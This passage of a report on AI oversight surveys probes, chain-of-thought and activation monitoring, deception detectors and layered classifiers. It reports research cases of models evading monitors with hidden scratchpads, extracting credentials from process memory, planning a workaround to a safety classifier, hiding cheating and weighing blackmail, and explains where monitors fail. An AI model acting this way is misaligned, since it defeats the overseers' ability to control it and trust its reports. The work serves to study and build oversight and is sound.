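Information in the activations is also of little use to an overseer whose tools cannot express it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three methods that turn activations into words: natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. A linear probe could detect information about a hint in the activations, but none of the three methods produced text that let a monitor use it.

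### The chain of thought as a record

A chain of thought is probably a more reliable guide to what an agent is working on than to why it made a decision. An agent that misstates why it preferred a supplier will usually still show that it was comparing suppliers. The main danger for topic monitoring is that an agent works on a subject its chain of thought leaves out. This happened in the copying experiment described earlier, where the model did a calculation while writing a sentence about a painting.

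In ordinary work, current chains of thought seem readable. Anthropic tested whether the wording of Opus 4.6's reasoning carried hidden information. It retrained the model's base version on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, with the reasoning either in its original words or paraphrased. Paraphrasing should have destroyed any hidden code, but the two resulting models did about equally well on competition problems. Most of what the model used in its written mathematics was therefore in the plain meaning of the text.

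The same system card reports less reassuring results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent must carry out a long task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed 18% of the time when the monitor could see its reasoning, and 46% of the time when it had an additional scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Visible reasoning is still useful, but an overseer can't assume that a topic the agent wants to hide will appear in it.

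*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites an OpenAI study as evidence that chains of thought become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more closely, and suggests that both findings can hold because the chain's role depends on the problem's difficulty. A model that can solve a problem internally may answer correctly whatever its chain contains. But when a problem needs more sequential steps than the model can manage internally, it does the computation in the written chain. In those experiments, this was true of every problem with a length of four or more for all models up to 14 billion parameters, and larger models were more likely to follow an edit to the chain.

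An overseer can therefore trust the chain of thought most on long, difficult work and least on subjects the model can handle without writing anything down. As models improve, they will be able to handle more subjects this way. The largest models in the study already scored near the top of the study's scale, so the study could not show whether their reliance on the chain would eventually fall.

New model designs could also move reasoning out of the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 Fortune report in which safety experts warned that the design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor. Researchers have begun to study the same question in looped models, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, 2026). If more reasoning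 moves into activations, reading them will become more valuable, though existing probes and lenses may need to change.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out what an agent is doing may be to ask it. The agent can answer from its transcript, much as an outside reader could, but it is less clear whether it can report computation that it did not write down.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could report changes to their own computation. The software altered one internal component while a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In matching sham runs, the software asked the same question without altering anything, so a model that always answered yes would score at chance. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' answers had an AUROC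 of 0.5007, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

The information was available inside the models, but they failed to report it in their answers. In the two models that Ferrara tested most closely, a linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in its test. Another model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

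Under more favourable conditions, untrained models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the vector for a concept at one of ten marked positions in a prompt and asked the model which position had been changed, if any. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position in 44% to 66% of altered runs on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. The researchers had tuned the layer and the strength of the change for accuracy and kept only the concepts that the models located best. Some models can therefore report some internal changes, but an overseer could not depend on these reports.

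Both experiments used artificial changes, and a model that fails to notice such a change might still report correctly that it had been thinking about passwords. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* comes closer to what an overseer needs because it trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, separate from the assistant that talks to users. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use the activations from the conversation.

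Some of the training questions asked the observer to predict what the assistant would do, with answers that came from sampling five real responses. Others concerned a trait, such as talking like a pirate, that a system prompt hidden from the observer had given the assistant. The researchers then tested the observer on different problems, including lying under pressure, cheating on programming tasks and changing an opinion to please the user. The average AUROC was:

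| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant, before observer training | 0.776 |
| Asking the assistant, after observer training | 0.892 |

(The last row uses new transcripts from the retrained assistant, whose behaviour had shifted somewhat.)

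Two larger models that were trained on the same questions but did not share the assistant's weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This is compatible with the small benefit that Oldfield and colleagues found for original activations, because processing a transcript with the same weights may help a good deal even if it makes little difference whether the activations come from the original run. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the two larger models also did worse than the outside model in the table, which was not trained on these questions.

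The observer's lead disappeared when the methods could reason before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and a much larger model that read only the transcript scoring 0.822. The study covered one model, had only 40 cheating cases and did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Its questions were also yes-or-no questions about misconduct, so it is not known how well an observer would name an unexpected topic.

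Any self-report may be dishonest, since a model that hides its work from the user may also hide it when asked. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model asked whether a finished transcript was a test may first work this out while answering.

### Cost and timing

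Activations have a stronger claim on cost. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of using a language model as a monitor, which in simplified form is

cost = (price per input token × tokens read) + (price per output token × tokens written × samples per verdict)

The first term depends on how often the monitor rereads earlier text. For a transcript of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole transcript so far after each message processes 105,000, although reusing stored computation reduces the compute needed for much of the rereading.

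A probe needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already processed the text. The small cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built needs roughly 700,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a text monitor that uses 10 billion parameters per token needs about 20 billion. The advantage is smaller in practice because scoring also takes up memory and time on the same hardware. When the probe shared the model's graphics processors instead of having its own, output fell by 4.8% with 64 users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

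The probe was also more accurate on long agent transcripts. With both methods set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Kimi K3 wasn't trained specifically for the task, and Raghav's results suggest that such training would have closed part of the gap. The probe's own training labels came from a language model that read the transcripts slowly and answered several questions about each passage. The probe's success therefore shows that it can reproduce careful reading with little compute, but doesn't show that it detects anything absent from the text.

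On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors had a better overall trade-off than the probe when the false-alarm rate had to stay below 10%. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% but wrongly flagged only 0.13%.

Probes can flag a problem in the middle of a sentence, whereas a text monitor usually runs only after a passage is complete. Kramár and colleagues note that probes often detect problems earlier than text classifiers. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model, the probe detected most of them before the answer began, which can be early enough to stop an action rather than only record it.

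The probe may still give little advance warning. In Raghav's experiment, on scenarios new to the probe, its AUROC was 0.96 for the call that leaked the secret, 0.75 for the call before it, and 0.53 for whether the agent would ever leak. The word-count classifier also worked from the input alone, so it could have given a warning just as early.

### Choosing a source

A text classifier is better when the topic is visible in the words, when requests come one at a time, or when the overseer has no access to the model's activations. The chain of thought is better for following long, difficult work and for investigating an alarm, because people can read it directly. Asking the agent is a quick way to find out what it has openly done, but a denial is weak evidence that it has done nothing else. A trained observer could make such answers more informative, although the evidence so far comes from one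 model.

Reading activations is useful when the overseer needs to check every token of a busy system, or suspects that the model has inferred something it has not written. A probe suits the first use because it takes little enough compute to run continuously, though it detects only what it was trained to detect. Natural language autoencoders suit the second because they can reveal something unexpected, as in the Russian case, but they take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript.

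Overseers can also combine sources, typically by running a probe on everything and sending what it flags to a slower, more careful monitor. The second monitor helps most when it has information the probe lacked. When Raghav stopped an agent only if both the probe and a text monitor flagged the same input, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. The second monitor would have new information if it checked the drafted reply before it was sent.

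## Thinking about a subject and intending to act on it

Even an accurate reading of a model's topic can mislead an overseer who treats it as a reading of intent. Suppose a monitor correctly reports that a model is reasoning about poison. The model may be planning a poisoning, warning someone about one, refusing to help with one or summarising a detective novel. The report would be the same in all four cases, but an overseer would want to respond to them very differently.

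### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between concepts, propositions and attitudes. "Poison" is a concept. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, such as "the soup contains poison". An attitude is the stance a system takes towards a proposition. The system might believe that the soup contains poison, want that to be true, intend to make it true, give it a probability of 0.2, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

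An overseer needs to know which concepts are active in a system, which proposition they form, and whether the system believes that proposition or has it as a goal. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may have one as its goal. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, since even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target.

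Philosophers have two main ideas about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. The first is that it depends on the information the state carries, so a pattern represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats in the input. The second is that it depends on how the system uses the state. On one common principle, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. These ideas roughly match the earlier distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses. A topic probe relies on the first idea, but whether poison is the model's goal depends mostly on the second.

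Researchers can extend probes from concepts to some beliefs. In a small invented world, for example, they know whether a key is in a chest, so they can train a probe to detect whether the model represents it as being there. Chalmers sees no obvious way to do the same for goals, because nobody has an independent record of a model's goals to use as labels.

### What a thought log would record

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's most relevant attitudes as they arise. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The invented logs below show what thought logging would add for the invoice agent from earlier sections.

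| Step | Topics, both agents | Thought log, agent 1 | Thought log, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices | Goal: reconcile the March invoices | Goal: reconcile the March invoices |
| 2 | Invoices, payroll server | Judgement (0.6): the missing invoice is on the payroll server | Judgement (0.6): the missing invoice is on the payroll server |
| 3 | Payroll server, passwords | Goal: find a password for the server | Judgement (0.9): I may not use a password for the server |

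The thought logs cover the same topics, and only the last line shows which agent to stop. Chalmers also suggests recording the earlier attitudes that led to each new one. That would show that the first agent wants the password because of a missing invoice, which calls for a different response than theft would.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active or important attitudes, but acknowledges that no broad and reliable method exists even for this. A sparse autoencoder could log active concepts, but someone would still have to work out how they fit together. Chalmers describes an early attempt by Feng and colleagues, in which one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches names to countries. Together they can produce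 a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". A similar method might distinguish "the supplier owes the customer" from "the customer owes the supplier", which a list of topics cannot do.

### Prohibitions that produce the signal

Telling a model to avoid a subject can make the model represent it. In the copying experiments described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues also told the model to ignore a concept. The concept then appeared in the Jacobian lens more often than when the model had no instruction about it, though much less often than when it was told to think about it. The concept appeared more often after "don't think about X" than after "ignore X". The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often.

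If a company tells its invoice agent never to touch payroll passwords, the topic of passwords may therefore show up in the agent's readings even when it obeys. The experiments used short passages, so they don't show how long the effect would last during a day's work. Designers could measure it by running the agent on harmless tasks with and without the prohibition, then set the alarm threshold using the runs that include it.

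Alarming words also appear when a model is only considering its situation. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. While the model read, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail". Just before it replied, the lens showed "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the scenario, so an overseer who took these words as a plan would have made the wrong prediction.

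### A risk signal with two effects

A feature for a dangerous subject can contribute to a dangerous action or help prevent it. In an episode described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from a running process's memory. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe or risky code was active intermittently and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

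The researchers then varied the strength of this feature and had the model continue from the same transcript. When they suppressed it, the model did not consider the memory search and continued the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model also searched for credentials less, but often because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

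Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and something negative about it. A weak signal can bring the action to mind and make it more likely, while a strong one can trigger refusal. This fits the results, but it means an overseer can't tell from the feature's activation alone whether the model is about to take the risk or refuse. The strength of the signal might help, but someone would have to find where the effect reverses for each feature and setting.

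In another episode, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan. However, descriptions from an activation verbaliser suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed the model was getting around a check, but did not show that it thought this was wrong.

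A model may also recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal readings indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

### Suspecting a test and talking about tests

The difference between a topic and a belief matters when researchers check whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its developers want to detect suspicions that do not appear in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 by flagging a transcript if any of 50 activation descriptions indicated a test. They found it hard to write instructions for the model that graded the descriptions, because many mentioned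 only the format or subject of a task. A phrase such as "GPQA-style question", which names a benchmark, counted as awareness, while "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

To validate the measure, they checked whether it responded to three changes that should affect the model's belief about its situation:

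- They compared 16 sets of test transcripts with transcripts from real use. The measure was generally higher on the tests.
- They strengthened or weakened a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations in this comparison, strengthening it raised the measure and weakening it lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

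These results support the measure, but they don't all separate belief from topic. The direction in the second check came from comparing a prompt that described the model as being tested with a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction could make the descriptions mention tests even if it only made the model think about testing. The first check is more convincing when the prompts don't mention tests. If the model is answering a chemistry question and the descriptions mention an evaluation, the idea must have come from the model's interpretation of its situation or from the verbaliser. Even then, the model might have recognised a familiar type of question without concluding that it was being tested, as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook.

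The measure flagged two ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The model had good reason to represent evaluations, because the user was asking for help with one. The measure is meant to detect the belief "someone is testing me", but the relevant proposition in these transcripts was something like "this code will test a model". Both involve evaluation, so the flag shows that the topic was present but not whether the model believed it was being tested.

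The rule for combining descriptions makes such errors more likely. If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

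Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview partly addressed the problem by removing test scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the remaining scenarios, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly without the model saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns in real coding transcripts showed such awareness. The audit also used a probe built by comparing prompts that announced a test with prompts that described the same situation without the announcement. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, possibly because it was partly detecting talk of testing.

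Interventions give stronger evidence that a representation works as a belief. In the blackmail scenario, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed these and related words from the activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested then fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The simplest explanation is that the model had treated the situation as fictional, which helped to restrain it. It still refused in most runs, often saying that blackmail was wrong. The experiment also makes the earlier "blackmail" reading look less like a plain false alarm, since the model did occasionally attempt blackmail when it took the situation to be real.

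### Deception probes

Deception is harder to detect than a topic because it depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to make someone else believe. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a common approach, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models that had been told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in situations such as insider trading, where models deceived without being told to.

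In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of these probes on examples that contained falsehoods but no attempt to mislead, to see whether the probes confused deception with related material. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game of giving only wrong answers. In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant, rehearsed a deceptive line as an actor, or translated one. The probes often classified these honest examples as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged, as Gupta and colleagues note, that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

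Subject matter is only one of the things such probes can pick up by mistake. In von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the main dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, each speaking either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astrologer. Many of eight earlier probes failed to pick out the false answers, especially when true and false answers followed the same character description. The researchers then built three further tests, each of which separates truth from something that usually accompanies it:

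| What the probe might be tracking | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the answer is | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes more likely |
| What the character believes | The character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Whether the answer follows instructions | The right answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it |

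Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and also separated true from false answers best. This suggests that some of the confusion comes from the probes' training data and that better data can remove it.

But the new probe uses a definition of lying that doesn't require an intention to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is openly playing a part, because users see the same false content either way. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's sincere errors as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's errors as lies. A probe that did perfectly on one set of labels would therefore do badly on the other. An overseer needs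 to decide whether to catch falsehoods or attempts to mislead before choosing a detector.

### From a topic to an attitude

A topic reading is still useful if an overseer treats it as a reason to look more closely. Anthropic used features this way while training Mythos Preview. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which any of these features was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. A pipeline based on Claude sorted these transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. People then read the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria by which its work would be scored. They found this transcript because of the feature, and could see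 from the model's commands what it was doing.

The timing of feature activity can also help show whether a model intends to act on a subject. In another episode, an early version of the model had instructions to stay out of some database records, which held the answer it was supposed to work out. It then wrote an overly broad search as it dealt with an unrelated problem, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. When the model later widened its confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious, features for avoiding suspicion were also active. Labeling the whole transcript "cheating" would not have distinguished the accidental search from the deliberate concealment. However, the model also wrote out much of its reasoning about the interval,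 so the text would have revealed the concealment.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that finer readings of a model's activations can capture more than the topic. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took descriptions of an activation at the end of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. Both versions were about rewards and even numbers, so the edit changed what the descriptions claimed but left their topic much the same.

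This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the interpretation is uncertain. The idea of a penalty might have made the model more obedient regardless of which numbers were penalised. Changing the description to say that odd numbers were penalised would have tested this, because obedience and the supposed belief would then have favoured different answers. The model's behaviour in this setting was also sensitive to the exact prompt.

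Gupta and colleagues argue that a probe's accuracy is not enough to support a claim about intent, which also needs interventions and tests of other explanations. By that standard, the evidence for reading some beliefs is promising, but it is much weaker for intentions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also found that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it, so a signal that detects it well may have little to do with what causes it. None of these experiments shows how often a reading of a model's intention is correct in ordinary work. For now, an overseer who sees "poison" in a reading will usually learn more about the model's intention from the surrounding text and from what the model does next.

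## Telling sanctioned work from unsanctioned work

An overseer who knows what a model is working on still has to decide whether anyone authorised it. The case for monitoring assumes that unsanctioned work usually involves topics or skills that the sanctioned task does not need, and that an overseer can tell the two apart without too many false alarms. Testing either assumption requires a description of the authorised work to compare with the monitoring results.

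### Sanctioned scope

A system's sanctioned scope is the work that the people responsible for it have authorised, along with any conditions on how it does that work and for whom. For example, the billing assistant's scope excludes tax and legal advice. The invoice agent's scope includes the condition that it may read the accounts but not change them.

The same topic can be within scope for one user and out of scope for another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a security flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders. A topic monitor would report "exploit development" in both cases, so the overseer also needs to know what the user is allowed to do.

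Few organisations write down the full scope of an AI system's work. In Chapter 21 of his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler observes that developers of machine translation never formally specify what it means to translate, and that the task is implicit in their training data, objectives and resource limits. Someone setting up an invoice agent probably writes a page of instructions and relies on common sense for the rest. An overseer therefore needs a stand-in for the scope, such as a list of permitted topics, a list of forbidden ones or a statistical model of normal work.

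### Permitted and forbidden topics

Let R be the set of topics and skills in a reading. With a permitted list P, the monitor raises an alarm if R contains anything outside P. With a forbidden list F, it raises an alarm if R contains anything in F. Suppose the invoice agent's permitted list is accounting, addition and business letters, and its forbidden list is passwords and weapons. The two lists, and a model of normal work, might then respond like this:

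| What the agent is doing | Reading | Permitted list | Forbidden list | Model of normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a bill | Accounting, addition | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Checking a pesticide maker's bill | Accounting, pesticides | Alarm | No alarm | Depends on how common such suppliers are |
| Looking for the payroll password | Accounting, passwords | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
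| Writing a poem | Poetry | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Embezzling money | Accounting, addition | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

A list of permitted subjects raises false alarms when authorised work involves a subject nobody thought to include, while a list of forbidden subjects misses unauthorised work that nobody anticipated. The permitted list suits a billing assistant better because its work is narrow and a false alarm does little harm. A general-purpose assistant may legitimately discuss almost anything, so its developers have little choice but to list the few subjects that worry them.

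The choice of detector depends on whether the list names permitted or forbidden topics. For a permitted list, the detector must be able to indicate that a topic is not on it, which TopicScope can't do because it has no "none" label. Enforcing a forbidden list requires labels fine enough to distinguish the prohibited subject from related harmless ones.

Most tools for enforcing either kind of list analyze text. Mallagundla and Patel's survey of earlier work describes NeMo Guardrails, which lets developers write rules that keep a conversation away from given topics. It also describes a method by Chua and colleagues that generates example prompts from a written description of the intended scope and trains a classifier to judge whether a user's prompt is relevant to the assistant's instructions. Designers don't have to list topics one by one, but the classifier examines only what the user asks,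 so it would miss an agent that starts looking for passwords halfway through an honest request.

### Learning what normal work looks like

Overseers can avoid lists by collecting examples of ordinary work and flagging whatever does not resemble them. Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, tried this with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around examples of a single class. In its most common form, it gives an activation h the score

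score(h) = Σ a(i) · exp(−γ‖h − h(i)‖²) − ρ

where the h(i) are stored examples of normal work and the a(i) are their weights. Each exponential measures similarity. It equals 1 if h matches the example exactly and approaches 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by γ. The constant ρ is the similarity needed to count as normal. Suppose there are two stored examples, each with weight 0.5, and ρ is 0.6. An activation with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and falls inside the boundary. One with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and falls outside.

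Pan used two open models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and treated first machine learning and then AI safety as the normal context. For each layer, Pan fitted a boundary to the activations from 20 texts on the subject. Pan then used 20 more texts, half of them off-topic, to choose the threshold that best separated the two groups, and another 20 for the final test. One on-topic text was "What are the components of an LSTM cell?" (an LSTM is a type of neural network), and one off-topic text was a request for a margarita recipe. Accuracy varied by layer and was very high in several.

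The experiment shows that the idea can work on an easy case, since cocktails are much further from neural networks than tax is from billing. It is too small to show how often such a detector would raise false alarms, because only ten of the test texts were on-topic. A detector that wrongly flags 26% of normal work would still flag none of ten on-topic texts about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

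Unlike the boundary, the threshold depended on off-topic examples. An overseer could instead score 10,000 ordinary sessions and set the threshold so that 1% of them score below it. The false-alarm rate would then be about 1% for as long as the work stayed the same. But the overseer would still need examples of unauthorised work to measure what share of it the detector caught.

Another difficulty is that unusual work may be legitimate. If the company buys a hotel, its invoice agent will start to process bills for laundry and breakfast supplies, and a detector fitted to last year's sessions may flag them all. Refitting the detector on recent sessions fixes this, but if the agent has regularly misbehaved in those sessions, the detector will treat the misbehaviour as normal. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the sessions the detector is fitted to.

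### Changes caused by outside material

A model can also serve as its own baseline. Agents read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and some of these contain instructions meant to divert the agent from its task. The resulting departure from the user's instructions is known as task drift. Abdelnabi and colleagues described a detector for it in *Get my drift?* (2024). It compares the model's activation before it reads the outside material with its activation afterwards:

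Δ = h(instructions and outside material) − h(instructions)

Suppose a user asks the invoice agent to summarise a supplier's letter. An ordinary letter changes the activation in ways that reflect its contents. If the letter also contains an instruction to forward a list of bank accounts, the change should reflect that new task as well. The subtraction removes much of what the user's request contributed, so the detector doesn't need a separate description of every task an agent might have. Training a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of change requires examples of material with and without such instructions.

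Abdelnabi and colleagues normally placed the text in a prompt template that drew out the model's current task. In tests on Mistral 7B, the linear probe depended less on this template than a more complex probe, which learned to place similar changes close together. Without the template, the linear probe still performed strongly at most layers, while the complex probe did significantly worse when it used the last 15 layers.

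This work dates from 2024, and developers have since trained models to resist such instructions directly. In an internal OpenAI test of attacks through third-party content, 0.21% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77%. Successful attacks were therefore about eighteen times rarer on that test, and at that rate a larger share of a drift detector's alarms would be false.

The comparison also detects only changes that come from outside, so it misses an agent that decides by itself to search for a password because an invoice is missing. Outside instructions can be legitimate, for example when a user asks the agent to follow the steps in an attached file.

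### Two-stage monitoring in use

According to Kramár and colleagues, the practice of running a fast detector on everything and a slower one on whatever it flags goes back to Viola and Jones's 2001 method for finding objects in images. In that method, a layer that needed little computation quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples, leaving the heavier computation for ambiguous ones.

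OpenAI uses such a system to enforce a forbidden list with two broad entries: biological and chemical risks, and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, fast topical classifiers check the messages in every GPT-6 Astra conversation for content related to either domain. Some read the model's activations, and others are updated versions of the classifiers for earlier models. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which part, if any, of a detailed list of threats the response falls under. The reasoner blocks high-risk responses.

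The topical classifiers only have to recognise biology, not tell a vaccine researcher from someone who wants to make a weapon. The reasoner then examines what the model is providing. This division suits topic readings, which identify a subject more reliably than an intention. Accepting a flag from any one classifier also reduces misses. If two classifiers each missed 10% of relevant content and their misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. Their combined false alarm rate would be nearly the sum of their individual rates, but a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time.

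For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has a safeguard that works while the model is still writing. If activation classifiers detect patterns that suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then resumes or stops it. A false alarm therefore causes a short delay rather than a refusal.

OpenAI reports an independent biology test by the organisation SecureBio, in which GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also refused more legitimate requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they do not measure the monitors alone.

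SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides more evidence about the monitors themselves. With its system-level classifiers off, an early version of this newer model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Versions with the full production safeguards always refused them. The classifiers presumably accounted for the difference until OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request on its own.

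*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that starts with a linear probe reading all of the model's layers. The probe was trained on a larger classifier's judgements, so it predicts whether an exchange is harmful and not just what it is about. Its score determines whether a second classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. If it does, the system averages the two scores before converting them into a probability, and uses the result to make the final decision. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the average is −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38. A strong score from the second classifier can therefore outweigh the probe's score, but the probe's score still affects the decision.

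The researchers calibrated their systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. At that rate, a million similar conversations would produce about 1,000 refusals, and nearly all of them would be mistaken if harmful requests are as rare as expected.

OpenAI uses more than two stages for its internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

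### How many alarms to expect

The need for several stages comes from the rarity of unsanctioned work. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are off-task, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Now suppose a second monitor examines only the flagged sessions, and keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones:

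| | Off-task sessions | Honest sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Kept by the second monitor | about 86 | about 100 | about 186 |

Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, a human team would need about 1,680 hours to review the alarms from the first monitor alone, but only 31 hours to review those that remain after the second. But the combined system misses about 14 of the 100 off-task sessions instead of 10.

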